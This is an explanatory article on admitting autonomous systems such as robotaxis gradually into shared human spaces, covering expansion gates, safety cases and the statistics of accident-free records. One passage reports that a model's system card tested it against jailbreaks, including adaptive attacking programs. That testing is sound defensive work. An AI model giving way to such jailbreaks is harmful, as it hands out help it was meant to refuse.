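# Moving Autonomous Systems from Separate Environments into Shared Human Spaces

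## What staged integration means

Staged integration means admitting an autonomous system to ordinary human settings gradually, with each expansion depending on how the system has performed so far. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task, without a person directing each one. Examples include factory robots, delivery robots, drones, driverless taxis, and software agents, which are programs that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Developers and regulators usually begin by restricting where these systems can operate, whom they can serve, or what they can access. The restriction may be a steel cage around a robot arm, a reserved block of airspace, a list of approved customers, or a withheld password. In the United States, Congress first directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring drones into the national airspace in 2012,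 and the FAA calls its method "phased, incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*.

### A robotaxi from the track to the city

Makers of self-driving cars test first in simulation, then on a closed track where the testers supply all the traffic, and only then on public roads, according to *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a comparison of virtual and physical testing. Engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, use the track to try out new software in staged encounters and to check their simulator against a real car, for instance by comparing hard braking in the two, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

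Public streets come next, with a person ready to take over. Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025) describes the plan for one city. Human drivers map the streets, then the software drives with a trained specialist in the driver's seat, first downtown and later across the city. The specialist leaves once the company has validated its technology on those streets. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company routinely compares the software's driving with an established baseline during this process and adjusts the software to local peculiarities.

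In the next stage, the cars drive with no one in the driver's seat. In November 2017, Waymo (2017) announced that part of its fleet had begun doing this in one area of the Phoenix region, and that the area would grow. In Denver, the company also limited who could ride. Its posts from the summer of 2026 describe driverless trips that would at first carry only Waymo employees. Public rides began on 1 September. Prentzel (2026) reported in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that the service was initially open only to selected people who had downloaded the app, with others to be added on a rolling basis.

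The track in this story is a segregated environment, where the operator keeps uninvolved people, vehicles or accounts out while the system runs. (Accounts matter for software agents, which may practise on dummy mailboxes before they touch real ones.) A Denver street is a shared environment, where the system meets people who did not choose to deal with it. It became one on the first day the software steered there, long before any paying passenger got in, because the cyclist in the next lane, unlike the employees in the back seat, had not agreed to take part.

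### Steps, gates and the evidence for them

An expansion step is a single increase in where, when, for whom or with what powers a system may operate. A gate is the decision on whether to take that step, together with the criteria for making it. Waymo calls its gate a readiness determination and requires one for a new software version, a major hardware change, the removal of the specialist or a significant widening of the driving conditions. Reviewers judge a particular version of the system, in a particular vehicle, for a particular use, and if they find it unready, Waymo postpones the step. Regulators may add their own gate to the same step. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the state's rules of April 2026, which require the maker of a light vehicle to complete 50,000 test miles with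 a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment.

A mileage figure is easy to check, but 50,000 miles on empty suburban roads are poor preparation for a city centre, so a gate must also specify the conditions it covers. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for, such as roads, speeds, weather and hours, its operational design domain. The standard definition, from the engineering society SAE International, expressly includes restrictions on geography and time of day. Geographic limits are simple to enforce. A geofence, a map boundary that the software will not cross, can rule out a trip before it begins, and Waymo's system rejects any origin, destination or route outside its area. Weather limits are harder to enforce because a storm can arrive mid-trip. The car must then detect that it has left its domain and come to a safe stop, so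 enforcement depends on how well the car perceives the conditions.

A safety case ties these things together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, takes this approach. So does a new UN regulation on automated driving, whose draft called for claims, arguments and supporting evidence from manufacturers, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. As a hypothetical example, a manufacturer might claim that a car will stop for pedestrians on streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour. The argument would divide this into narrower claims that the sensors have enough range, the software recognises a person in time, and the brakes still work if one actuator fails. Each of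 these then needs its own tests. The format is useful because a critic can challenge a specific step in the argument. Some risk remains even when a system is "safe enough", since all transport carries some, and UL 4600 likewise aims to avoid unreasonable risk.

Once the system is running, its operators track both lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators record harm that has already happened, such as injuries and collisions, while leading indicators are early warning signs, such as near misses. California now collects both by requiring manufacturers to report collisions, hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles. Collisions are closer to what people care about, but they accumulate slowly when a fleet is small. Hard braking shows up much sooner but is harder to interpret, because the car may have detected a child too late or detected one that a human driver would have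 missed. A leading indicator is therefore of little use until it has been shown to correlate with the harm it is supposed to predict.

### Five kinds of boundary

Place is the most visible boundary on an autonomous system, as with Waymo's geofence, but an operator or a regulator can also confine a system in time. Under the California rules, local emergency officials may declare a temporary zone around an incident. A company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message and keep them out until the incident is over, when the zone expires, unlike an ordinary geofence.

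A boundary on users limits who may choose to interact with the system, as with the selected riders in Denver. A boundary of legal status is less visible, since two identical cars may drive down the same California street, one under a testing permit and the other under a commercial deployment permit. A regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited trial of a product under adjusted legal rules, also creates a legal boundary. Permissions are technical grants that let a software agent read, write, spend, send or run something. An email assistant might have permission to read messages and draft replies, but not to send them. Removing the specialist from a robotaxi is the closest equivalent, because the streets and the car stay the same but the software can now finish a manoeuvre that nobody on board can overrule.

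These boundaries protect different people. Restricting a service to employees spares the public the risk of riding in it but doesn't protect pedestrians. A geofence protects only people outside it. Withholding permission to send protects every possible recipient. A permit works because the company wants to keep it, not because it physically stops anything.

An expansion step may relax one boundary and leave the others unchanged. In August 2026 Waymo opened its Dallas service to anyone with the app, after previously carrying only people from an interest list. Public riders still could not travel on the city's freeways, where the company had not yet begun driverless testing. That summer Waymo was also starting to drive a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist in the driver's seat, although its older models had long operated without one. Whether Waymo's system is "driverless" or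 a city is "open" therefore depends on the vehicle, the roads, and the riders.

Moving one boundary at a time makes it easier to trace a problem to its cause. If a company admits new riders, adds freeways and starts driving in snow in the same week, and near misses then double, nobody can tell which change was responsible. The changes are never fully separate, though, because admitting new users can also change the driving. Opening the service to everyone in Dallas leaves the map the same but probably alters the trips, with more visitors, more late nights and more crowded kerbs outside stadiums.

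### Why containment and evidence pull apart

Confining an autonomous system limits harm and produces evidence. If the software fails to recognise a pedestrian on a test track, only a dummy is at risk. Testers can also repeat a scene, vary one thing and record the result. Both are easiest in a simple setting where the testers control everything. But the next setting will be complex and outside their control, and the more it differs from the first, the less testers can infer from a good result in the first.

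*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes the problems with both road and simulator testing. Road testing exposes other road users to the failures that testers are looking for. Simulator testing avoids that risk, but if the simulation is easier than real driving, it creates "false confidence" because failures that would occur on the street never appear. Engineers can also spend their time on faults that exist only in the simulation.

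Testing a real car on a real track closes only part of this gap. Participants in the interviews for *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017) reported that they could hardly recreate a traffic scene on a proving ground without simplifying it, and that at the time they could not recreate complex scenes with several moving objects. In *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?*, Chen, Arief and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers had rarely examined the proving grounds themselves. Chen and colleagues took typical situations from recordings of ordinary driving and assessed how well three well-known facilities could accommodate them. Any segregated environment should be assessed for how well it can accommodate ordinary situations.

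*Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) warns of overfitting, where developers who know the test conditions in advance end up with a system that suits those conditions and little else. This can happen on a track, in a simulator or in a fixed test area on public roads. It is less likely on open roads because nobody controls the conditions there. *Towards Identifying and Closing Gaps in Assurance of Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2020) notes that real-world trials bring events that nobody anticipated, but are also riskier for third parties, hard to repeat, and poor at revealing where in the system a fault arose.

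The conflict is sharper for some hazards than for others. When engineers can already describe a hazard, such as a car running a red light, they may well learn more from a contained test than from the street, because they can stage in an afternoon what a driver might not meet in years. Waymo runs its software through thousands of simulated emergencies for this reason. Containment is least useful for hazards that nobody thought to stage, which are a large part of what makes a shared environment different.

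With a specialist at the wheel, the software can drive in real traffic while a person protects the public from its mistakes. But when the specialist takes over, no one can observe what would have happened had the software kept control. Waymo's engineers therefore simulate it, including how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted. The company regards the method as highly credible because the software drove for the vast majority of the time. That reasoning holds for ordinary miles, but the dangerous moments are simulated, and Waymo acknowledges a fair degree of uncertainty about how people would have behaved in them.

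Every setting has this difficulty, so regulators have asked for evidence from several. UN News (2026) reports that the UN regulation requires manufacturers to support their case through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, show that their virtual tools are credible, and keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment.

### The step-by-step principle in EU law

Lawmakers had earlier faced the same problem with living things. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) governs the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs), such as altered crops, into the environment. Recital 24 in its preamble sets out a "step by step" principle, under which "the containment of GMOs is reduced and the scale of release increased gradually", but only if an evaluation of the earlier steps, in terms of human health and the environment, "indicates that the next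 step can be taken". The preamble to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), which the 2001 directive replaced, contains almost the same sentence.

The directive already contains most of the vocabulary of staged integration. It treats containment and scale as separate quantities, so a grower might take a crop out of the greenhouse and still plant only a small plot. The gate between stages depends on results, not on the passage of time or a lack of complaints. Recital 25 addresses the conflict between containment and evidence by requiring satisfactory field testing in ecosystems that a product's use could affect before the product reaches the market. The directive also draws a legal boundary between research releases and marketing, with separate rules for each, and recital 48 adds a time limit, since a first consent to market a product should run for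 a fixed period.

Such caution is needed, according to recital 4, because organisms may reproduce and cross frontiers, and the effects may be irreversible. The comparison with machines is imperfect, because Waymo's on-call engineers can restrict part or all of its fleet at any hour, while nobody can restrict pollen that way. A software agent falls between the two. Its operator can withdraw its permissions immediately, but cannot recall a message it has sent or, in many cases, money it has paid. The harder a step's consequences are to undo, the stronger the case for making the step small and demanding more evidence first, though recital 24 does not specify how much.

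## What an accident-free record can prove

Statisticians can calculate how much evidence an accident-free record supplies if the system keeps the same hardware and software and meets the same mix of roads, weather and traffic throughout. Each mile then carries the same small chance of an accident, whatever happened in the miles before it. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, conceded that these assumptions are normally wrong but argued that the calculation is useful as a best case. A claim that fails even when every past mile is treated as relevant is overoptimistic. How far the evidence carries over to a new city or software version is a separate problem.

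### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal accident in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a rate of p or worse must choose a distance so long that a car that bad would probably have failed along the way. For 95% confidence, such a car should have no more than a 5% chance of getting through:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

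The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. By the time of the report, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

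More common harms are much easier to test. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the rule requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. But even a good car will probably have an accident within the required distance. Over a distance of 3/p, a car as dangerous as the benchmark would have three accidents on average, and a car twice as safe would have one and a half, which leaves it only a 22% chance of passing. Once accidents occur, the tester has to estimate their rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

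"95% confidence" means that a car exactly at the benchmark would pass the test about 5% of the time, not that a car that has passed has a 95% probability of being safe. If every car a company submitted were slightly worse than the benchmark, nearly one in twenty would pass, and all of those would be unsafe.

The argument is older than self-driving cars. Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND paper cited neither of two aerospace papers that had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years earlier. Aviation rules require the probability of catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/p rule, showing this before certification would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure.

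The benchmark is open to dispute. Koopman (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that human accident rates vary greatly with circumstances, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark, such as by comparing their own low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving. Halving the benchmark rate doubles the miles required. RAND's figure includes motorcyclists, who die at about twenty times the overall rate per mile, so excluding them would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test for a car.

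### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

RAND's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. In practice, engineers have also reviewed its design, run simulations and fitted independent safety monitors, which are simpler programs that watch the main driving software and can stop the car. Bayesian inference can take account of this work. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible accident rates, called the prior, and updates it as the car drives more miles. But hardly anyone can justify a whole distribution. In the slides *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini complains that the usual advice, to pick a standard mathematical curve, requires engineers "to pretend they know more than they do". When the data include few or no accidents, the shape of that curve can determine the result.

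*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than a goal g. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim under test.

The worst prior for a clean record has only two points, with 90% of the probability on a car that barely meets the goal g and 10% on a car barely worse than the benchmark p. A far more dangerous car is less of a worry because it would probably have killed someone already. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of the good car have grown by a factor of about e^((p − g)n).

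Zhao and colleagues set g at a hundredth of the human death rate and ask how far the car must drive to show with 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to multiply them by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Starting from even odds, the formula gives about 273 million miles, nearly the same as RAND's answer.

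Strong prior evidence can therefore reduce the driving required by about 200 million miles, but only if the prior confidence is justified. The 69 million miles of driving cannot show whether 90% was the right starting level of confidence. Under this method, no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the assessor's original goal.

Proving a claim takes far fewer miles where the stakes are lower. Zhao and colleagues give the example of industrial or farm vehicles in restricted areas, where the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim to be proved is one in 1,000. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicles meet the goal needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, against about 3,000 under the classical rule. A segregated environment can therefore make a claim provable, though a weaker one.

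### When the record contains a failure

Zhao and colleagues then suppose that a car kills someone, and that its maker finds no fault in the design, attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. For the assessor who began at 90%, their formula raises the total requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. RAND's classical formula raises it much less, from 275 million to about 435 million.

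The conservative figure jumps after a death because the worst-case prior changes. The most damaging assumption about a good car is now that it hardly ever kills anyone, since a death is then very hard to explain unless the car is bad. To keep the requirement from growing without limit, Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines fail even when the software is perfect. Raising that floor to one death in 10¹² miles, which is still ten thousand times safer than human drivers, cuts the requirement to about 920 million miles. A company and a regulator who agree about the car, the death and the 90% could therefore still disagree by hundreds of millions of miles about how much driving is needed, if they assume different floors.

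The level of detail in the log also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there was none. A coarse log records that the monitor failed but not which way. While the record is clean, every version of their calculation requires the same number of correct decisions. After a single failure, the required numbers differ. In one case, where the failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor with the detailed log needs around 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence, while one with the coarse log needs roughly a thousandth as many. If the assessor's prior belief covers only the total failure rate and sets no minimum for each type, an assessor with the detailed log can never regain that confidence.

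A less detailed log can make a sceptic more confident. A sceptic may suspect that a good monitor almost never misses a danger, so one missed danger is very strong evidence against the monitor. If the log doesn't distinguish missed dangers from needless stops, the sceptic can't draw that conclusion from a failure. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every mix of failures the log allows and keep the lowest confidence. Their numbers are illustrative and don't translate into crashes per mile, but the result still matters to operators, who decide what to log long before they know what an assessor will ask.

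Salako and Muhammad also relax the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. Easy conditions tend to persist, so a poor monitor can make a long run of correct decisions by luck. Once the assessor allows for this, worst-case confidence rises with the first stretch of correct decisions, then levels off and eventually falls towards zero, because a long perfect record could equally well mean that the monitor has faced only easy conditions.

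### The confidence horizon

A company that wants to add a few cars next month cannot use a test that takes a decade. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask the more modest question of how likely the system is to get through a stated amount of future operation without an accident. Their "confidence horizon" is the longest stretch of operation for which that probability stays above a chosen level.

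Their simplest version starts from a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all, meaning that its own design will never cause an accident. With probability 1 − P it has such a fault, and nobody knows how often the fault will strike. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have come through its past operation cleanly. Its chance of coming through that and then k times as much again is x multiplied by itself k + 1 times. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of no accident in the future stretch, given a clean past, is:

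[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Since x is unknown, the cautious assessor takes whichever value between 0 and 1 makes the result smallest.

In an example with P = 0.9 and k = 5, the company wants to operate five times as much as it has so far. If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have had an accident by now, so the clean record is strong evidence that this one is sound. If x is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably not cause an accident in the next stretch either. The risk is highest at x ≈ 0.69, where a faulty system has a 69% chance of a clean record so far and an 84% chance of an accident in the next stretch. The clean record lowers the probability that the company's system is faulty from 10% to about 7%. Multiplying this by 84% gives a 6% risk, so the chance of no accident is guaranteed to be at least about 0.94.

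The formula depends on distance only through the ratio of future to past miles, so a thousand accident-free miles support the next five thousand exactly as well as a million support the next five million. But the gain is small, and Bishop and colleagues write that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air". Before the system had driven at all, the assessor could already count on a 90% chance of no accident over any distance, because P was 0.9. The accident-free record raises that only to 94%.

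### Growing a fleet on a clean record

Each accident-free stretch supports a longer one, so a company can use the horizon to plan its growth. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a test fleet in which each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. From simulation and track tests, the company is 80% confident that its cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, a rate low enough to treat as zero in a short trial. It will accept a 10% risk of an accident at each step, so it needs 90% confidence. With P = 0.8, k is then 3.

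Suppose one car drives for a month without an accident. That vehicle-month supports three more, so three cars can drive in the second month. The record is then four vehicle-months, which would support twelve more, and the company runs nine cars in the third month. It now has thirteen accident-free vehicle-months and a horizon of thirty-nine more. If it stops adding cars, the nine cars will take about 4.3 months to drive those thirty-nine, and the horizon will keep getting longer as long as they have no accidents.

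This schedule is weakest in the first month, because putting the system on the road is the one step the calculation doesn't control. There is no record yet, so the formula guarantees only the 80% the company started with, and the risk may be as high as 20%, twice what the company was willing to accept later.

A growing fleet also reaches the horizon sooner. Suppose new vehicles join at a constant rate and each drives the same amount every month. The fleet grows in proportion to time t, and its total operation grows in proportion to t². To reach k + 1 times the operation so far, the company needs √(k + 1) times the time so far, so the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the past. With k = 5, one clean year covers five more years for a fleet of fixed size and about a year and five months for a growing one. The ratio is the same whether the company adds ten cars a month or a thousand.

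Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior probability of no dangerous fault that an assessor would need for various horizons:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past (k) | Same horizon in calendar time, for a steadily growing fleet | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
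| 5 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The top row is the most encouraging. An assessor who gives the system only even odds of being free of dangerous faults can still be 95% confident of no accidents over a further stretch a fifth as long as the record. In the bottom row, the record adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence.

A sudden expansion shortens the horizon. In another of their examples, five vehicles run in a restricted site for two years, then a factory starts delivering ten a month, and the horizon drops to about ten months. If the factory instead delivers three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A regulator could limit the size of each expansion so that the horizon stays long enough to notice a problem and act on it.

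### Where the method stops working

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their result is narrow. They consider it plausible that a simple safety monitor on a mine truck or a factory crane has a real chance of containing no dangerous fault, but they would not claim this for cars sold to the public, which must handle complicated traffic and still reach their destinations in reasonable time. For those cars, an assessor can replace "no fault" with "a very low accident rate", as in the fleet example. This works only while the fleet is small enough for the assumed rate to add little risk. After that, the assessor needs new evidence from outside the driving record, such as further simulation, because miles alone can never push the estimate below the assumed rate.

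The simplest form of the calculation stops working after one accident, because P, the probability that accidents are impossible, falls to zero. Bishop and colleagues think that is a fair response early on, since a car that is supposed to have one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has only a 0.1% chance of having one in its first 100,000. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and in 2022 they had no method for the period after the first accident but before there are enough accidents for ordinary statistics.

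Another question is where P comes from. Systems that were expensive to develop and check have gone into service with glaring faults. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy it. Engineers on both projects were presumably highly confident before launch.

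### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a talk called *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that starting from a belief that the system is probably perfect does not solve the problem. He raised the same objection to releasing software updates in phases. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he wrote that 'Driver-out "safety testing" is unsafe' and that bootstrapping will not fix it.

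The formula supports him on one point. In the fleet example, there is a 20% chance that the company is wrong about its cars, and it would find out by having an accident, a risk that nobody on the street agreed to. Bishop and colleagues can reply that their method limits this risk, and that a company without a method would probably expand faster. Their reply is compatible with his objection, because limiting the risk of an accident does not settle whether the company was entitled to impose it.

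Koopman proposes basing confidence on the safety case instead of on miles without a crash. Koopman and Wagner (2020) had already described how this might work in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. They accept that nobody will have conclusive proof on the first day of deployment. They imagine a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road tests, all without incident. A hazard that turns up once in 100 million miles has better than a one in three chance of being absent from the recordings, and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. One such hazard may not matter much, but there may be a great many, and together they could turn up often.

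Koopman and Wagner would let the developer deploy anyway if it meets four conditions. It must do as much testing and analysis as is practicable, enough to support a reasonable expectation that the system is safe. Its engineering must follow established standards. It must monitor the system in service and correct problems, including near misses, without waiting for a trend in crashes. Finally, it must have a strong enough safety culture not to use later updates as an excuse for a poor first release. They call the result a positive trust balance.

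If a car brakes too late and narrowly misses a cyclist, the simplest reading of the horizon formula counts another clean mile, whereas Koopman and Wagner's scheme treats the near miss as contradicting a claim in the safety case, and the developer has to respond. Near misses are a leading indicator of accidents, so this should reveal a bad system sooner and with less harm to the public. Bishop and colleagues allow something similar, since their "mishap" can be any breach of a safety limit, although a stricter definition makes a clean record much harder to achieve.

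Positive trust balance has its own weakness, the lack of a stopping rule. Koopman and Wagner do not say how large the remaining uncertainty may be, or how many cars a developer may run while reducing it. Outsiders will also find a developer's safety culture harder to check than its mileage. The horizon formula does give a number for the size of the next step, if the assessor can defend P. The obvious place to defend P is a safety case, and Strigini lists linking the two among the steps needed before any company could apply the method.

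## Whether evidence from one setting holds in the next

A clean safety record is evidence about a particular system in the conditions where it operated. Expansion changes the system or the conditions, so a company whose vehicles have driven safely in one city still has to show that their record is evidence of safety in the next.

### From City A to City B

Zhao and colleagues extended their conservative method to this problem. Suppose a car has driven some distance in City A without killing anyone, and its maker wants to deploy it in City B. As before, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal in A, which is a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. The assessor also has some confidence that B is no more dangerous for this car than A. The method calculates how many miles the car must drive in B without a death before the assessor can be 95% confident that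 it is at least as safe there as human drivers.

For A alone, 69 million miles are enough. If the car has driven exactly that far in A, the requirement for B is:

| Confidence that B is no more dangerous than A | Death-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

An assessor who is certain about B can count every mile in A as a mile in B. A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement because of how the worst-case prior allocates that doubt. At 99% confidence, the prior contains three possibilities. The car may meet its goal in both cities (89%), be slightly worse than human drivers in both (10%), or be almost flawless in A and slightly worse than human drivers in B (1%). A car that is slightly worse in both cities has only a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so a clean record in A roughly halves the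 weight of that possibility. But a car that is almost flawless in A is almost certain to have a clean record there, so the record is no evidence against the 1% possibility. After 69 million miles, confidence in B is about 94%, just short of the target.

At 80% confidence, the possibility that the system is flawless in A but bad in B starts with a weight of 20%. After 69 million miles in A, confidence in B is only about 74%. By the same formula, more driving in A can't raise it above about 77%, so the company has to drive in B. Without any record from A, it would have needed about 190 million miles in B, and its 69 million miles in A have saved it very little of that driving.

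B needs more than twice the driving that A did, even though the assessor already has A's record and thinks B is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that a strong belief about the car's design supported the claim about A, while the claim about B relies on a comparison between cities, which is weaker evidence. An assessor who has direct evidence about how the design will perform in B should therefore use it.

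The formula also has a "too good to be true" effect. Even a car that meets its goal will eventually kill someone, so a long enough record without deaths in A starts to favour the possibility that the car is flawless there, and that possibility counts against B. At 99% confidence, the case for B would fail only after about 14 billion death-free miles in A. For a farm vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, it would fail after only about 15,000 failure-free miles.

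The equations contain only two unknown death rates and a belief about which is larger, so Zhao and colleagues use them unchanged for a software update, with Version A and Version B in place of the cities. The 1% is then the chance that the update made the car more dangerous, and the old version's mileage does not affect that chance. If the company enters a new city and updates the software at the same time, with a 1% doubt about each, the combined doubt may be as high as 2%, and the requirement rises from 19 million miles to about 35 million.

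### Four ways a good record can mislead

The simplest problem is new conditions, but a city can also be more dangerous because familiar conditions that the car handles badly are more common there. Suppose a car fails on one trip in 1,000 in rain and one in 100,000 when it is dry. In a city where it rains on 1% of trips, the car fails on about 2 trips in 100,000. Where it rains on 30% of trips, it fails on about 31 in 100,000. For this reason, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines a setting by how often each kind of scene occurs in it, as well as by which scenes can occur.

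A changed system is harder to assess, because an update can remove known faults and add unknown ones. Zhao and colleagues mention one argument for treating the accident rate as roughly constant anyway. If a simple safety monitor catches most of the main software's failures, and engineers update that software but not the monitor, the car may stay about as safe. The researchers call this only a first approximation, because new software changes which failures the monitor has to catch.

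People also adapt to the machines. Pedestrians who learn that a robotaxi always stops may start walking out in front of it, and a supervisor who has watched a system make a thousand good decisions may stop checking it. A trial that ends before people have adjusted will miss both changes. With AI models, some people adapt deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to give help it should refuse. Results on a fixed set of old jailbreaks reveal little about new ones, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used to generate training data. It also ran tests in which the attacker read each answer and adjusted its approach, and the model passed only if the model withstood every attempt. These attackers were programs, though, and human attackers keep working after release.

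Finally, evidence from one robot may not hold for many. One delivery robot waiting at a kerb is no trouble, but thirty at the same kerb block the pavement, and no one could have predicted this from their individual records. Larger deployments also bring correlated failure, in which the same fault affects many units at once because they share software or infrastructure.

### How a whole fleet can fail at once

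Suppose human drivers of 1,000 cars have two accidents a day in total. A company replaces them with 1,000 autonomous cars that have no accidents except on about one day in 1,000, when a faulty map update makes every car crash. Over 1,000 days, the human drivers have 2,000 accidents and the autonomous cars have about 1,000, so the autonomous fleet is twice as safe on average. But its accidents all happen on the same morning, when a city wouldn't have enough ambulances to respond to them.

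The usual statistics would not reveal the danger. After 100 days without an accident, the company has a record of 100,000 car-days. If it treats each car-day as an independent trial, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the accident rate is below one in 33,000 car-days, but the true rate is one in 1,000. A shared fault had only 100 chances to appear, one for each day, and a 90% chance of not appearing at all. If the company instead counts each day as one trial, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a fleet-wide failure is below about 3% a day.

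Adding cars to a fleet doesn't produce evidence about shared failures any faster, and it makes the eventual failure worse. Shared failures also make the confidence horizon less reliable for a growing fleet, because a horizon measured in vehicle-months counts each car separately even though all of them would have failed together. Sending each update to a few cars first helps with faulty updates, but not with a power cut or a failed mobile network, and many robotaxis have already stalled during outages. Software agents have the same weakness when thousands of them run on one model.

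### What can partly bridge the gap

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues try to justify believing that the new setting is no worse by comparing the two settings feature by feature. In their example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and is about to drive there in spring and summer. Weather and traffic data suggest that adverse scenes, such as rain combined with poor visibility, make up 14% of the colder months and 9% of the warmer ones. They therefore assign 90% confidence that the warmer months are no more dangerous. They also assume, for each season separately, 80% confidence that the car fails in no more than one scene in 10,000.

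With these beliefs, 1,000 failure-free scenes from the colder months replace about 120 from the warmer ones. If the car has already completed 200 warm-season scenes without failure, the 1,000 older scenes raise confidence from 84% to 90% that it fails in no more than one scene in 1,000, and the benefit then levels off. This gain is modest and depends on a judgement, because the drop from 14% to 9% supports the direction of the belief but does not show that the confidence should be 90% rather than 70%. Summer may also bring more cyclists, which a list of adverse weather would miss.

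Such a comparison needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that record the software version and conditions for every decision, so that an assessor can select, for example, dry daytime driving at junctions with traffic lights. If a company has logged only its mileage, nobody can later work out how much of the driving in City A resembled driving in City B. With a detailed log, engineers can reweight City A's results to match City B and simulate the conditions that City A lacked, though the simulated results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

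Engineers can also run the system in the new setting without letting it act. The software receives live data and records what it would have done while a person drives. This exposes it to real conditions at no risk to the public. But when the software would have driven differently from the person, engineers have to simulate what would have happened next, as Waymo does after a specialist takes over.

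In supervised operation, the software acts while a person stands ready to intervene. This is the closest of these methods to real deployment, and companies track how often the supervisor takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. A falling rate may mean that the software has improved or that supervisors trust it more.

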